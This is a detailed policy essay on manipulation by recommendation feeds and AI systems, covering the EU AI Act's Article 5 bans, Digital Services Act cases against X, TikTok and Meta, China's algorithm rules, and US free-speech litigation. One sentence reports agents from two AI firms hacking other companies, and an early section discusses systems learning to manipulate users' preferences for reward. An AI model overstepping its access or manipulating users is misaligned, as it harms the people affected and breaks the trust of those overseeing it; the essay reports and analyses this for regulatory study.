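Carroll, Chan and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. If the definition requires intent, investigators have to measure it, and researchers don't yet agree how. If it doesn't, the definition includes flukes. Many systems try random actions during training, and one of these might be covert, harmful and well rewarded without being part of any pattern.

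One proposal, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher by its own model of the world and its own goals. That model is hard to find because many systems, including language models, don't store one in a form people can read directly.

Another approach, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tests whether a system acts differently when its actions have different effects. In the invented example, material matching the user's present tastes produced 4.0 units of engagement over ten days, while the other material produced 5.7 because it shifted her tastes. Suppose engineers retrain the system in a simulation where tastes never change. The other material now produces only 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 units, so a long-horizon system goes back to serving her present tastes, which shows that its earlier choice depended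 on changing them. A short-horizon system serves her present tastes in both simulations, so any change it causes is a side effect.

Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial feed because they would need access to the training set-up and a realistic simulation of users. Companies have the access, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that proof of manipulation would damage the companies' reputations.

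The law doesn't treat intent consistently either. The United States requires intent for market manipulation, but the United Kingdom doesn't. Most American rules on deceptive trade practices don't require it, but the legal scholar Lauren Willis has observed that courts still treat it as key evidence.

The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position. In her view, someone can manipulate without being aware of intending to, if they have some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. This fits feeds rather well, because a company that pursued engagement and ignored evidence of how its system was getting it would be reckless, even if nobody there wanted to change anyone's politics.

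### The four conditions in Article 5

The first two bans in Article 5 of the AI Act concern manipulation. The European Commission explains how it reads these bans in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission noted in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

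Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of the following conditions, with a plausible causal link between them.

**Technique.** To be banned, a system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly to notice, sounds too quiet to notice, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can count even if people are aware of it, provided they can't control or resist it, so the ban is wider than the definition by Susser and his co-authors.

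The Commission reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" appears to require intent. A system might learn to manipulate from its training data, for instance, or because manipulation earns higher ratings from the people who assess its answers. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues on this point. It exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm. This distinction between incidental and other manipulation is close to Klenk's distinction between accidents and functions.

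A court could still take "purposefully" more literally. The Commission itself says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because they interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The objective can be that of the provider, the user or the system itself. An effect is enough without any objective, even if it is only likely and hasn't happened yet. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise hard without rest or water. If the provider took no precautions and a heart attack was foreseeable, the ban would apply even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

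**Impaired decision.** The distortion must "appreciably" reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. According to the Commission, "appreciably" means substantially, so a minor influence isn't enough. Regulators should normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but can look at particular individuals when the influence is personalized.

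Evidence from experiments is hard to apply to this condition. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to reject the investigations into Donald Trump. This implies the feed changed the answers of at least five or six people in every hundred, but it doesn't show who they were or that the average user's judgement suffered.

**Significant harm.** Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says that broader harm to society can add to these. Regulators should consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is. But its guidelines require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

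This last point probably excludes the kind of effect from feeds that worries people most. In the invented example of ten million users, a shift too small for any of them to notice changed 400,000 votes, but none of those voters suffered significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about profiling for political advertising, which could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

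Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to make one. The Commission's examples include a game that hooks children with unpredictable, personalized rewards, and software that targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. Loneliness doesn't qualify as a vulnerability, since it can happen to anyone. A lonely man of 40 therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), although Article 5(1)(b) would protect a lonely boy of 14 because of his age.

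### How feeds, sounds and images fare

The Commission treats at least some recommender systems as lawful, describing personalized recommendations "based on transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls" as persuasion. An opaque feed with no controls doesn't fit that description, but this alone doesn't make it manipulative. The Commission also concludes that a music service that detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match is unlikely to cause significant harm if it avoids playing too many depressing songs. For platforms' own ranking systems, it points to separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

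The guidelines cover sensory influence more directly. They treat a system as purposefully manipulative if it uses sounds or images to alter people's moods, for example by making them anxious, and this influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. They class a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam as deceptive. The Commission also calls it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

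The ban probably wouldn't apply to the feed on X. Even if a regulator accepted that promoting activists was a manipulative technique, a less favourable view of President Zelensky isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury. Showing a pool that doesn't exist is a deceptive technique, but the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply, since most people visit a house before paying for it and a disappointed hotel guest loses only the price of a room. An authoritative voice that sells headphones probably does too little harm as well. One that sells ruinous loans might break the law, and if it exploited the confusion of elderly customers, it could fall under Article 5(1)(b).

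Some of this conduct may still be illegal under EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. That law doesn't require significant harm, so it would cover the false pool more easily than the AI Act would. But it protects people as consumers, so it doesn't help someone whose feed has changed her political views.

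The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, reports that several experts who discussed the draft Act thought it targeted the consequences of manipulation more than manipulation itself. The final version bans a practice only if it both uses a forbidden technique (or exploits a protected vulnerability) and has serious consequences.

### Complaints about the draft that still apply

The Commission's 2021 draft was even narrower. It banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable because of age or disability, but only when someone used the system "in order to" distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Much of the best-known criticism is of that draft, and the European Parliament's amendments addressed some of it.

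In *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, Matija Franklin and his co-authors argue that the law should deal with changes in preferences. They say that behaviour shapes preferences and vice versa, so a system that steers what people do may also change what they want. They want companies to identify and avoid changes to preferences that people haven't consented to, and they want lost time and lost autonomy to count as harms.

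| Criticism of the draft | Who made it | Position in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only subliminal techniques | Franklin and co-authors, Cohen | Fixed: manipulative and deceptive techniques added |
| Ignores financial harm | Cohen's objection to a narrow list of harms | Fixed, but harm must now be "significant" |
| Ignores weaknesses specific to an individual | Franklin and co-authors, Cohen | Still missing from Article 5(1)(b); Article 5(1)(a) may cover them |
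| Ignores harm to democracy | Cohen | Largely stands: such harm can add to other harms |
| Ignores changed preferences | Franklin and co-authors | Stands: a harmful change in behaviour is still necessary |
| Doesn't count lost time | Franklin and co-authors | Stands |
| Doesn't count lost autonomy | Franklin and co-authors | Partly met: impaired choice is a condition, but not a harm in itself |
| Allows experiments on users without consent | Franklin and co-authors | Stands, unless an experiment meets all the conditions |

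Cohen's main objection is that the draft sorted people into vulnerable groups and everyone else. Machine learning can find a weakness specific to one person, such as a well-paid lawyer's habit of shopping recklessly after arguments. Personalized influence also escapes public discussion. Shoppers know the tactic of ending prices in .99 because everyone sees the same price tags, but nobody else sees an advert that software has designed to reach one person on a bad evening.

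Article 5(1)(a) now partly addresses this, since the Commission cites personalized messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of manipulation. But the lawyer still can't use Article 5(1)(b), so a regulator would have to prove that the system had impaired her decision. How much this matters depends on how well personalization works. In Kim and colleagues' Korean study of persuasive images, adding viewers' values to the model barely improved its predictions. Cohen describes a growing capability, but the experiments on images don't yet show a large effect.

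Cohen also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on subliminal techniques. Manipulators won't confess, and once a viewer notices a hidden image, it arguably isn't subliminal any more. These problems remain, but they matter less now that regulators can base a case on the other techniques.

A rule against changing users' preferences needs a baseline, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain why choosing one is political. Regulators could compare a user's tastes with what they would have been under a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. If the user would have moved to the left or right anyway, someone has to decide whether that shift counts as natural.

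Lost time is easier to measure, provided someone asks users how much time they want to spend. Suppose a woman says she wants to spend 30 minutes a day on a video app, and its feed keeps her there for 50. The extra 20 minutes a day add up to about 120 hours a year. But she may have underestimated how much she would enjoy the app, and a good novel can also keep people up later than they planned.

Franklin and his co-authors also discuss Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. They write that the coroner held the algorithms responsible for her death, but in 2022 the coroner concluded only that online material had contributed to it in a more than minimal way. Death is the gravest harm that Article 5 covers, and Article 5(1)(b) would protect her because of her age. A regulator would still have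 to show that the ranking system exploited her vulnerability and distorted her behaviour, which is harder than showing that the material contributed to her death.

### The risk of banning ordinary advertising

Critics of a broad ban worry that it would prohibit much of advertising. A law that adopted Klenk's account and dropped the harm condition could cover jingles, pictures of new cars at sunset and the smell of baking bread. Carroll, Chan and colleagues, who also worry about manipulation, point out that almost any AI system that deals with people will influence them, and that some exist for that purpose. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Frightening pictures of the effects of smoking may tell people nothing new, yet many of us wouldn't call them manipulative.

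According to a recital in the AI Act (an explanatory note at the start of the law), common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative. The Commission adds that the same applies to adverts personalized by AI, unless they use a banned technique in a harmful way.

Cohen would reply that manipulation is wrong even when it does people good, because it takes away their chance to consider whose aims they are serving. That is a reasonable moral position, but it would be hard to turn into a ban with fines of €35 million. Cohen also accepts that eradicating manipulation is a fanciful goal.

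The worry that a ban would outlaw ordinary advertising is a strong reason to keep the harm condition, but a much weaker reason not to add new kinds of harm, such as lost time. If lost time counted, an ordinary advert would still be legal because it takes only seconds of anyone's day, while a feed that kept children up every night might not be.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so neither deals with persuasion.

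National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for supervision, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

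The enforcement that has made news concerns matters other than manipulation. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 24 August 2026 was the first time the AI Office formally asked developers of general-purpose models for information. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. A manipulation case would be harder to bring. Hacking leaves records on the victim's computers, but to show that a feed distorted someone's decision, a regulator has to establish what that person would otherwise have done.

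### What AI developers have promised

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission lists "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks these rules address (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply. It describes manipulation in terms of persuasion, deception and personalized targeting, particularly in long conversations.

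That description covers more than text. If a general-purpose model generates a voice or a photograph for a deception campaign, the developer should include that risk in its assessment. But the code doesn't cover a model that only ranks posts, however many people it influences, because such a model isn't general-purpose.

The main laboratories' safety frameworks differ on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage rules and other policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for manipulation.

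None of these 2025 frameworks sets a separate threshold for influence through images, tone of voice or the selection of content. Google's comes closest, because a persuasive voice assistant could fall under its manipulation level. But it assesses the capabilities of Google DeepMind's most advanced models, not how YouTube chooses the next video.

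## Should law govern how feeds are designed, or leave the choice to users?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 comes closer than any other law to governing how YouTube chooses the next video. It requires the largest companies to look for risks in their own ranking systems and reduce them, and to let users opt out of personalized ranking. The duties on risk apply even when no individual is likely to suffer significant harm, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

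Legal duties on feed design make most sense if feeds change their users or the public debate around them, while an opt-out makes most sense if people already know what they want and only lack a way to choose it. In the United States, both approaches also raise the question of whether ranking is speech protected from government regulation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative and addictive designs, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. The possible effect of ranking on what people write is an even better reason for design rules. Someone who leaves an algorithmic feed can't stop politicians from writing for it, so if ranking makes public debate angrier, letting users opt out solves only part of the problem.

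The strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Five articles matter most for feeds:

| Article | What companies must do | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and why some count for more than others | The exact weights |
| 34 | Assess risks to public debate, elections, health, minors and basic rights every year, and before releasing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks | A standard way to measure them |
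| 35 | Reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, such as testing and changing the ranking | Any numerical target |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user | Any duty to make it the default |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to approved researchers who study these risks | Any right for researchers to run experiments |

Article 27 covers all but the smallest platforms, and the other four cover only the very large services. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

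The law firm Freshfields reads Article 27 as requiring neither a full list of parameters nor their individual weights. On that reading, the explanation a platform gives its users is much less useful. In the invented example of the town square, the complaint outranked the photograph once a reply was worth more than about 1.7 likes. A platform could truthfully write that replies count for more than likes, but its users still couldn't tell which post would come first.

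Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". This covers effects that Article 5 of the AI Act probably misses, such as a slight shift in the opinions of millions of voters. But the DSA doesn't define such effects, and the company makes the first assessment itself.

A company that decides for itself what its risk report covers can leave out the riskiest part. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the example of X, whose three published annual risk reports don't mention Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. Users have used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appear undressed. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

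### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

| Company | Date | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | Deceptive design, advertising transparency, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine |
| X | January 2026 | Risks from its recommender system | Existing investigation extended |
| TikTok | February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations | Preliminary finding |
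| Meta | April 2026 | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| TikTok | November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

The fine against X, described in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*, didn't concern ranking. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

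The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023. On 26 January 2026, it widened that investigation and opened a new one into Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The wider investigation includes X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, according to IT-Online's reprint of the announcement. The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026.

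The European Commission went furthest on TikTok. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission found that TikTok had noticed some of these problems in its own risk assessments but hadn't analysed them properly. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. So almost three years of investigating X's ranking had not yet led to a comparable finding.

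The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls easier to reach, according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

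There is some evidence for the first of these changes. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the resulting feed contained less anger and hostility. However, their study looked at politics on Twitter, not videos about weight loss. The case for dropping viewing time is weaker, because a platform could give more weight to likes and comments instead. On X, predicted replies, not viewing time, seem to have done the most to promote provocative posts.

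The April finding against Meta is about which children can open accounts. The Commission has also been investigating Meta's recommender systems since 2024, over rabbit holes and the company's former policy of showing people less political content.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the off switch

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out its main provisions. Article 10 would prohibit businesses of any kind from running online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments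 had taken a position when the Commission published the text.

The proposal partly answers the complaint that existing law ignores lost time. Consumer law protects people's commercial decisions, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as one under the proposal. A feed that keeps someone scrolling 20 minutes longer than she intended could then be an unfair practice even if she buys nothing.

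Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily visits. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted the features to be opt-in. People who answer such consultations aren't typical consumers, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

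The off switch might not cover ranking itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes it as applying to features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee encouraging it. A regulator could argue that a ranking formula based on predicted engagement fits this description. But according to BHRRC's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*, an opt-out from algorithmic recommendations was a separate option under consideration in early 2025, which suggests that officials didn't treat it as the same thing as the off switch.

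Another proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, would give children more protection. It would forbid social media and video platforms to operate in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that these rules would apply unless the company has established that the user is over 18. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

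TikTok prefers risk assessments to bans on particular features. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarizes the company's argument that the science of digital addiction is still developing and that screen time is a poor proxy for harm. TikTok has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right about screen time, which doesn't distinguish an hour of recipes from an hour of videos about self-harm.

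### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has had detailed rules since 1 March 2022, when its *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* came into force. Several articles resemble European law. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is recommending content and publish its basic principles. They must also offer either recommendations that don't use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can select or delete the interest tags a company has attached to them, which is more specific than anything in the DSA. Companies may not build models that induce addiction or excessive spending.

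Other articles concern opinion directly. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", officials' term for uplifting content in line with Communist Party policy. Article 11 requires them to show such content prominently on home pages, in trending lists and in pop-ups. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment. In a campaign that began in November 2024, regulators also told platforms to stop trapping users in "information cocoons", the Chinese term for filter bubbles.

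The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but officials can also order a service to stop updating its content, which is a far more serious threat to a news or video app.

China requires platforms to offer an off switch for recommendations and to promote certain views, and the same regulator enforces both requirements. Supporters of design rules elsewhere can fairly say that an off switch isn't authoritarian just because China requires one. But a government with the power to inspect and correct ranking for its effects on society could use that power either to give users more control or to promote the views it favors.

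### Leaving the choice to users

People want different things from a feed, and they know what they want better than any official does. If a woman uses X to follow a football club and her neighbour uses it to argue about taxes, one legally required ranking is unlikely to suit them both. Letting each of them choose also means the state doesn't have to decide which posts are good for people.

Americans seem to prefer chronological feeds to the usual algorithmic default. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a September 2026 finding that 46% prefer chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. They may use social media more because they like what the algorithm picks. Alternatively, the algorithm may have led them to use social media heavily, and they may have grown used to it without liking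 it any more than other people do. The poll can't distinguish these explanations. Both could be true, since people whose Facebook feeds became chronological in 2020 spent about a fifth less time there.

People who state a preference may not change a setting to match it. In the 2023 experiment on X, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, although switching took one tap. X users and YouGov's respondents are different populations, but the gap between stated preference and use is what one would expect if many people keep the default.

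**Opt-outs.** Companies can make opting out difficult. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back to the feed based on profiling, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to keep Dutch users' choice of feed in place. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), platforms should present both options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and stop collecting data for the profiled feed while the other one is on.

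A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. The version TikTok introduced in 2023 showed videos popular locally and around the world. Such a feed doesn't depend on the viewer's history, but it still promotes whatever gets the most engagement. The MusicLab experiment showed how strongly a popularity ranking can concentrate attention, even when everyone sees the same list.

On X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effect on opinions, perhaps because people kept following activists they had found through it. If that explanation is right, an opt-out would do more for new users than for those who have followed the algorithm's suggestions since 2016. A better opt-out would also list the accounts a user first found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them.

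Louis Barclay, a British developer, built a cruder version of this, a browser extension called Unfollow Everything that emptied a person's Facebook feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. Facebook threatened him with legal action and banned him in 2021. Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, later asked a federal court to declare that he could lawfully release a similar tool, but the judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't built it yet.

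Buttons such as "not interested" let people correct a feed without leaving it. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with more than 22,000 volunteers. "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The Commission similarly found that TikTok's "not interested" button did little to reduce how often the app recommended harmful videos.

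**Outside ranking services.** A more ambitious idea is to let other organizations rank the feed. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", software from independent companies that would sit between a platform and its users. A newspaper, a church or a university could offer a ranking, and each user would pick one. Bluesky already works somewhat like this. The DSA doesn't require platforms to allow outside ranking services.

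The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the best evidence that outsiders can build working feeds for the large platforms. But Stray and colleagues assigned people to the rankings, so they didn't learn who would have chosen to use them. Someone who enjoys political fights might pick an angrier feed than X now provides. Outside services would also need access to posts by a user's friends, who may not want to share them with those services, and somebody would have to pay for scoring millions of posts a day.

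None of these choices fully protects a user from the effect of ranking on what other people write. In the invented example of angry posts, if one person opts out after a year, 23% of the posts they see are still angry, compared with 10% if no feed had ever been ranked.

Mass opt-outs would help more, including for people who stay on the algorithmic feed. If 46% of the audience in that example had used chronological feeds from the start, writers would have gained less from angry posts, and 17% of new posts would be angry after a year instead of 23%. That assumes everyone reads the same amount, but the heaviest users make up more of any writer's audience and tend to prefer the algorithm.

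### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits how American governments can regulate the design of feeds. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting certain political content. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both, and the Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

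The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But in the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed. She wrote that a platform exercises editorial judgement when it removes or demotes posts under its own content standards, just as a newspaper editor does when selecting other people's articles. A state can't interfere with that judgement "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, objected that this part of the opinion wasn't binding.

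In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court wasn't dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett also suggested that the answer might differ for an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. Much of the later litigation concerns this question, which the Court left open. Florida's case is still going on. In June 2026 a federal judge again defended the protection of content moderation but refused to decide the case without a trial, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

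If a platform's recommendations count as its own speech, the platform may be easier to sue over them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing a website over content that someone else provided. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", sued the company for recommending it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned from *Moody* that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, they aren't someone else's content, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from claims over them. The court didn't decide whether TikTok was liable.

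States have tried to restrict personalized feeds for minors. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Such a feed is roughly one that recommends other users' posts based on the minor's data. New York passed a similar law that year. Meta and other companies challenged California's law, and in August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block it. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila found such feeds to be a "mirror" of users' own interests, not the platform's speech.

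Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that the law violates teenagers' own free-speech rights by keeping recommended posts from them.

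X's published formula doesn't fit well with the mirror comparison, which is close to the view that people mostly see what they would have chosen anyway. The same user's predicted reactions can put either the photograph of the town square or the complaint first, depending on the weights the platform chooses. X also lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and filters out gore. A court could call these decisions editorial judgement, but it could also say that a weight chosen to keep people on the site expresses no opinion about the posts, unlike the content standards in *Moody*.

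According to Techdirt, the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled in June 2026 in favour of an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media. In October NetChoice argued in court against an Arkansas law that would ban algorithms and design features that could cause a user to attempt suicide, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

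### Rules that favour no viewpoint

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule about design need not favour any opinion. A law could require an off switch, a pause after an hour or a chronological feed that stays on once chosen, and it would apply equally to socialist and conservative posts. American courts judge such content-neutral rules less strictly than rules based on content. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

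Neutral rules can still have unequal effects. An experiment found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones in 2023, so a ban on engagement ranking would have reduced conservatives' reach more than liberals'. The Supreme Court has held that a rule with a neutral purpose can remain neutral even if it affects some messages more than others. But legislators who knew of this result would know which party stood to gain from a ban, and the ban's opponents would doubt that its purpose was neutral.

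Date order is about the most neutral ranking a law could require, but in 2020 it had no detectable effect on polarization. Moving hostile posts down did have an effect, but a law requiring it would have to define hostility, and officials would then be judging political speech. Requiring feeds to add reliable news would take an official list of reliable outlets. If a government defended a neutral rule as a cure for polarization, the companies' lawyers would cite the null results from Facebook.

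For minors, a state can instead justify regulating feeds by citing lost sleep or compulsive use, neither of which is obviously partisan. The European finding on TikTok is less neutral because it specifically concerns videos about sadness and body image. An American court would probably view singling out such videos as regulating content, however good the reason.

### Tests, holdout groups and audits

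A regulator could find out what a feed does before deciding what to require. Companies already compare versions of their products on random groups of users, but usually to measure engagement.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized test before launch | Early effects of a change on attention and survey answers | Slow effects, and effects on people outside the test |
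| Holdout group | Effects over months or years | Changes that reach both groups |
| Audit with automated accounts | What the feed recommends to a given type of user | Whether anybody's opinions change |

Suppose a regulator requires platforms to test feed changes before launch, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in some attitude. Each test would need about 17,400 people in each of two groups, or roughly 35,000 in total, which is fewer than one in a thousand users of a platform with 45 million. At €20 a person, the completed surveys would cost about €700,000. A large company could easily afford that for a major redesign, but not for each of the small changes it makes every week. A three-month test would also delay the release by three months, which may cost the company more than the surveys.

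The company and the regulator would also have to agree in advance on one main outcome to measure, because testing many outcomes makes a false alarm more likely.

In a holdout, a small random group keeps an older or simpler feed while everyone else gets the new one. If 1% of 45 million users stayed on a chronological feed for a year and one in twenty answered a survey, the group would contain 22,500 respondents. Comparing them with the same number of ordinary users would detect a shift of about 0.026 SD, close to the whole effect of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Including new users from their first day would also help show whether an algorithm has lasting effects on people with no existing follow list.

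The company would have to log every change to the ordinary feed, or the comparison would have the problem that Bagchi and colleagues found in the Facebook experiment. To detect changes in what people write, the company would have to hold out whole communities, which is far more disruptive.

Researchers can audit a feed cheaply, and without the company's help, by using automated accounts. These can show, for example, how quickly TikTok responds to an account that imitates a lonely teenager. A good audit would pair accounts with the same history and let only one of each pair follow the recommendations, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did on YouTube. The DSA already requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but those audits check whether the company has met its duties and don't measure whether the feed has changed anyone's mind.

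European law provides part of the basis for such tests. Regulators can ask very large platforms to explain how they test their recommender systems, and the Commission's 2025 rules on data access let researchers request the results of companies' own experiments. The DSA does not expressly require companies to ask their users about politics. EU privacy law also gives political opinions special protection, so a survey of them would normally need explicit consent. The people who consent may differ from those who don't.

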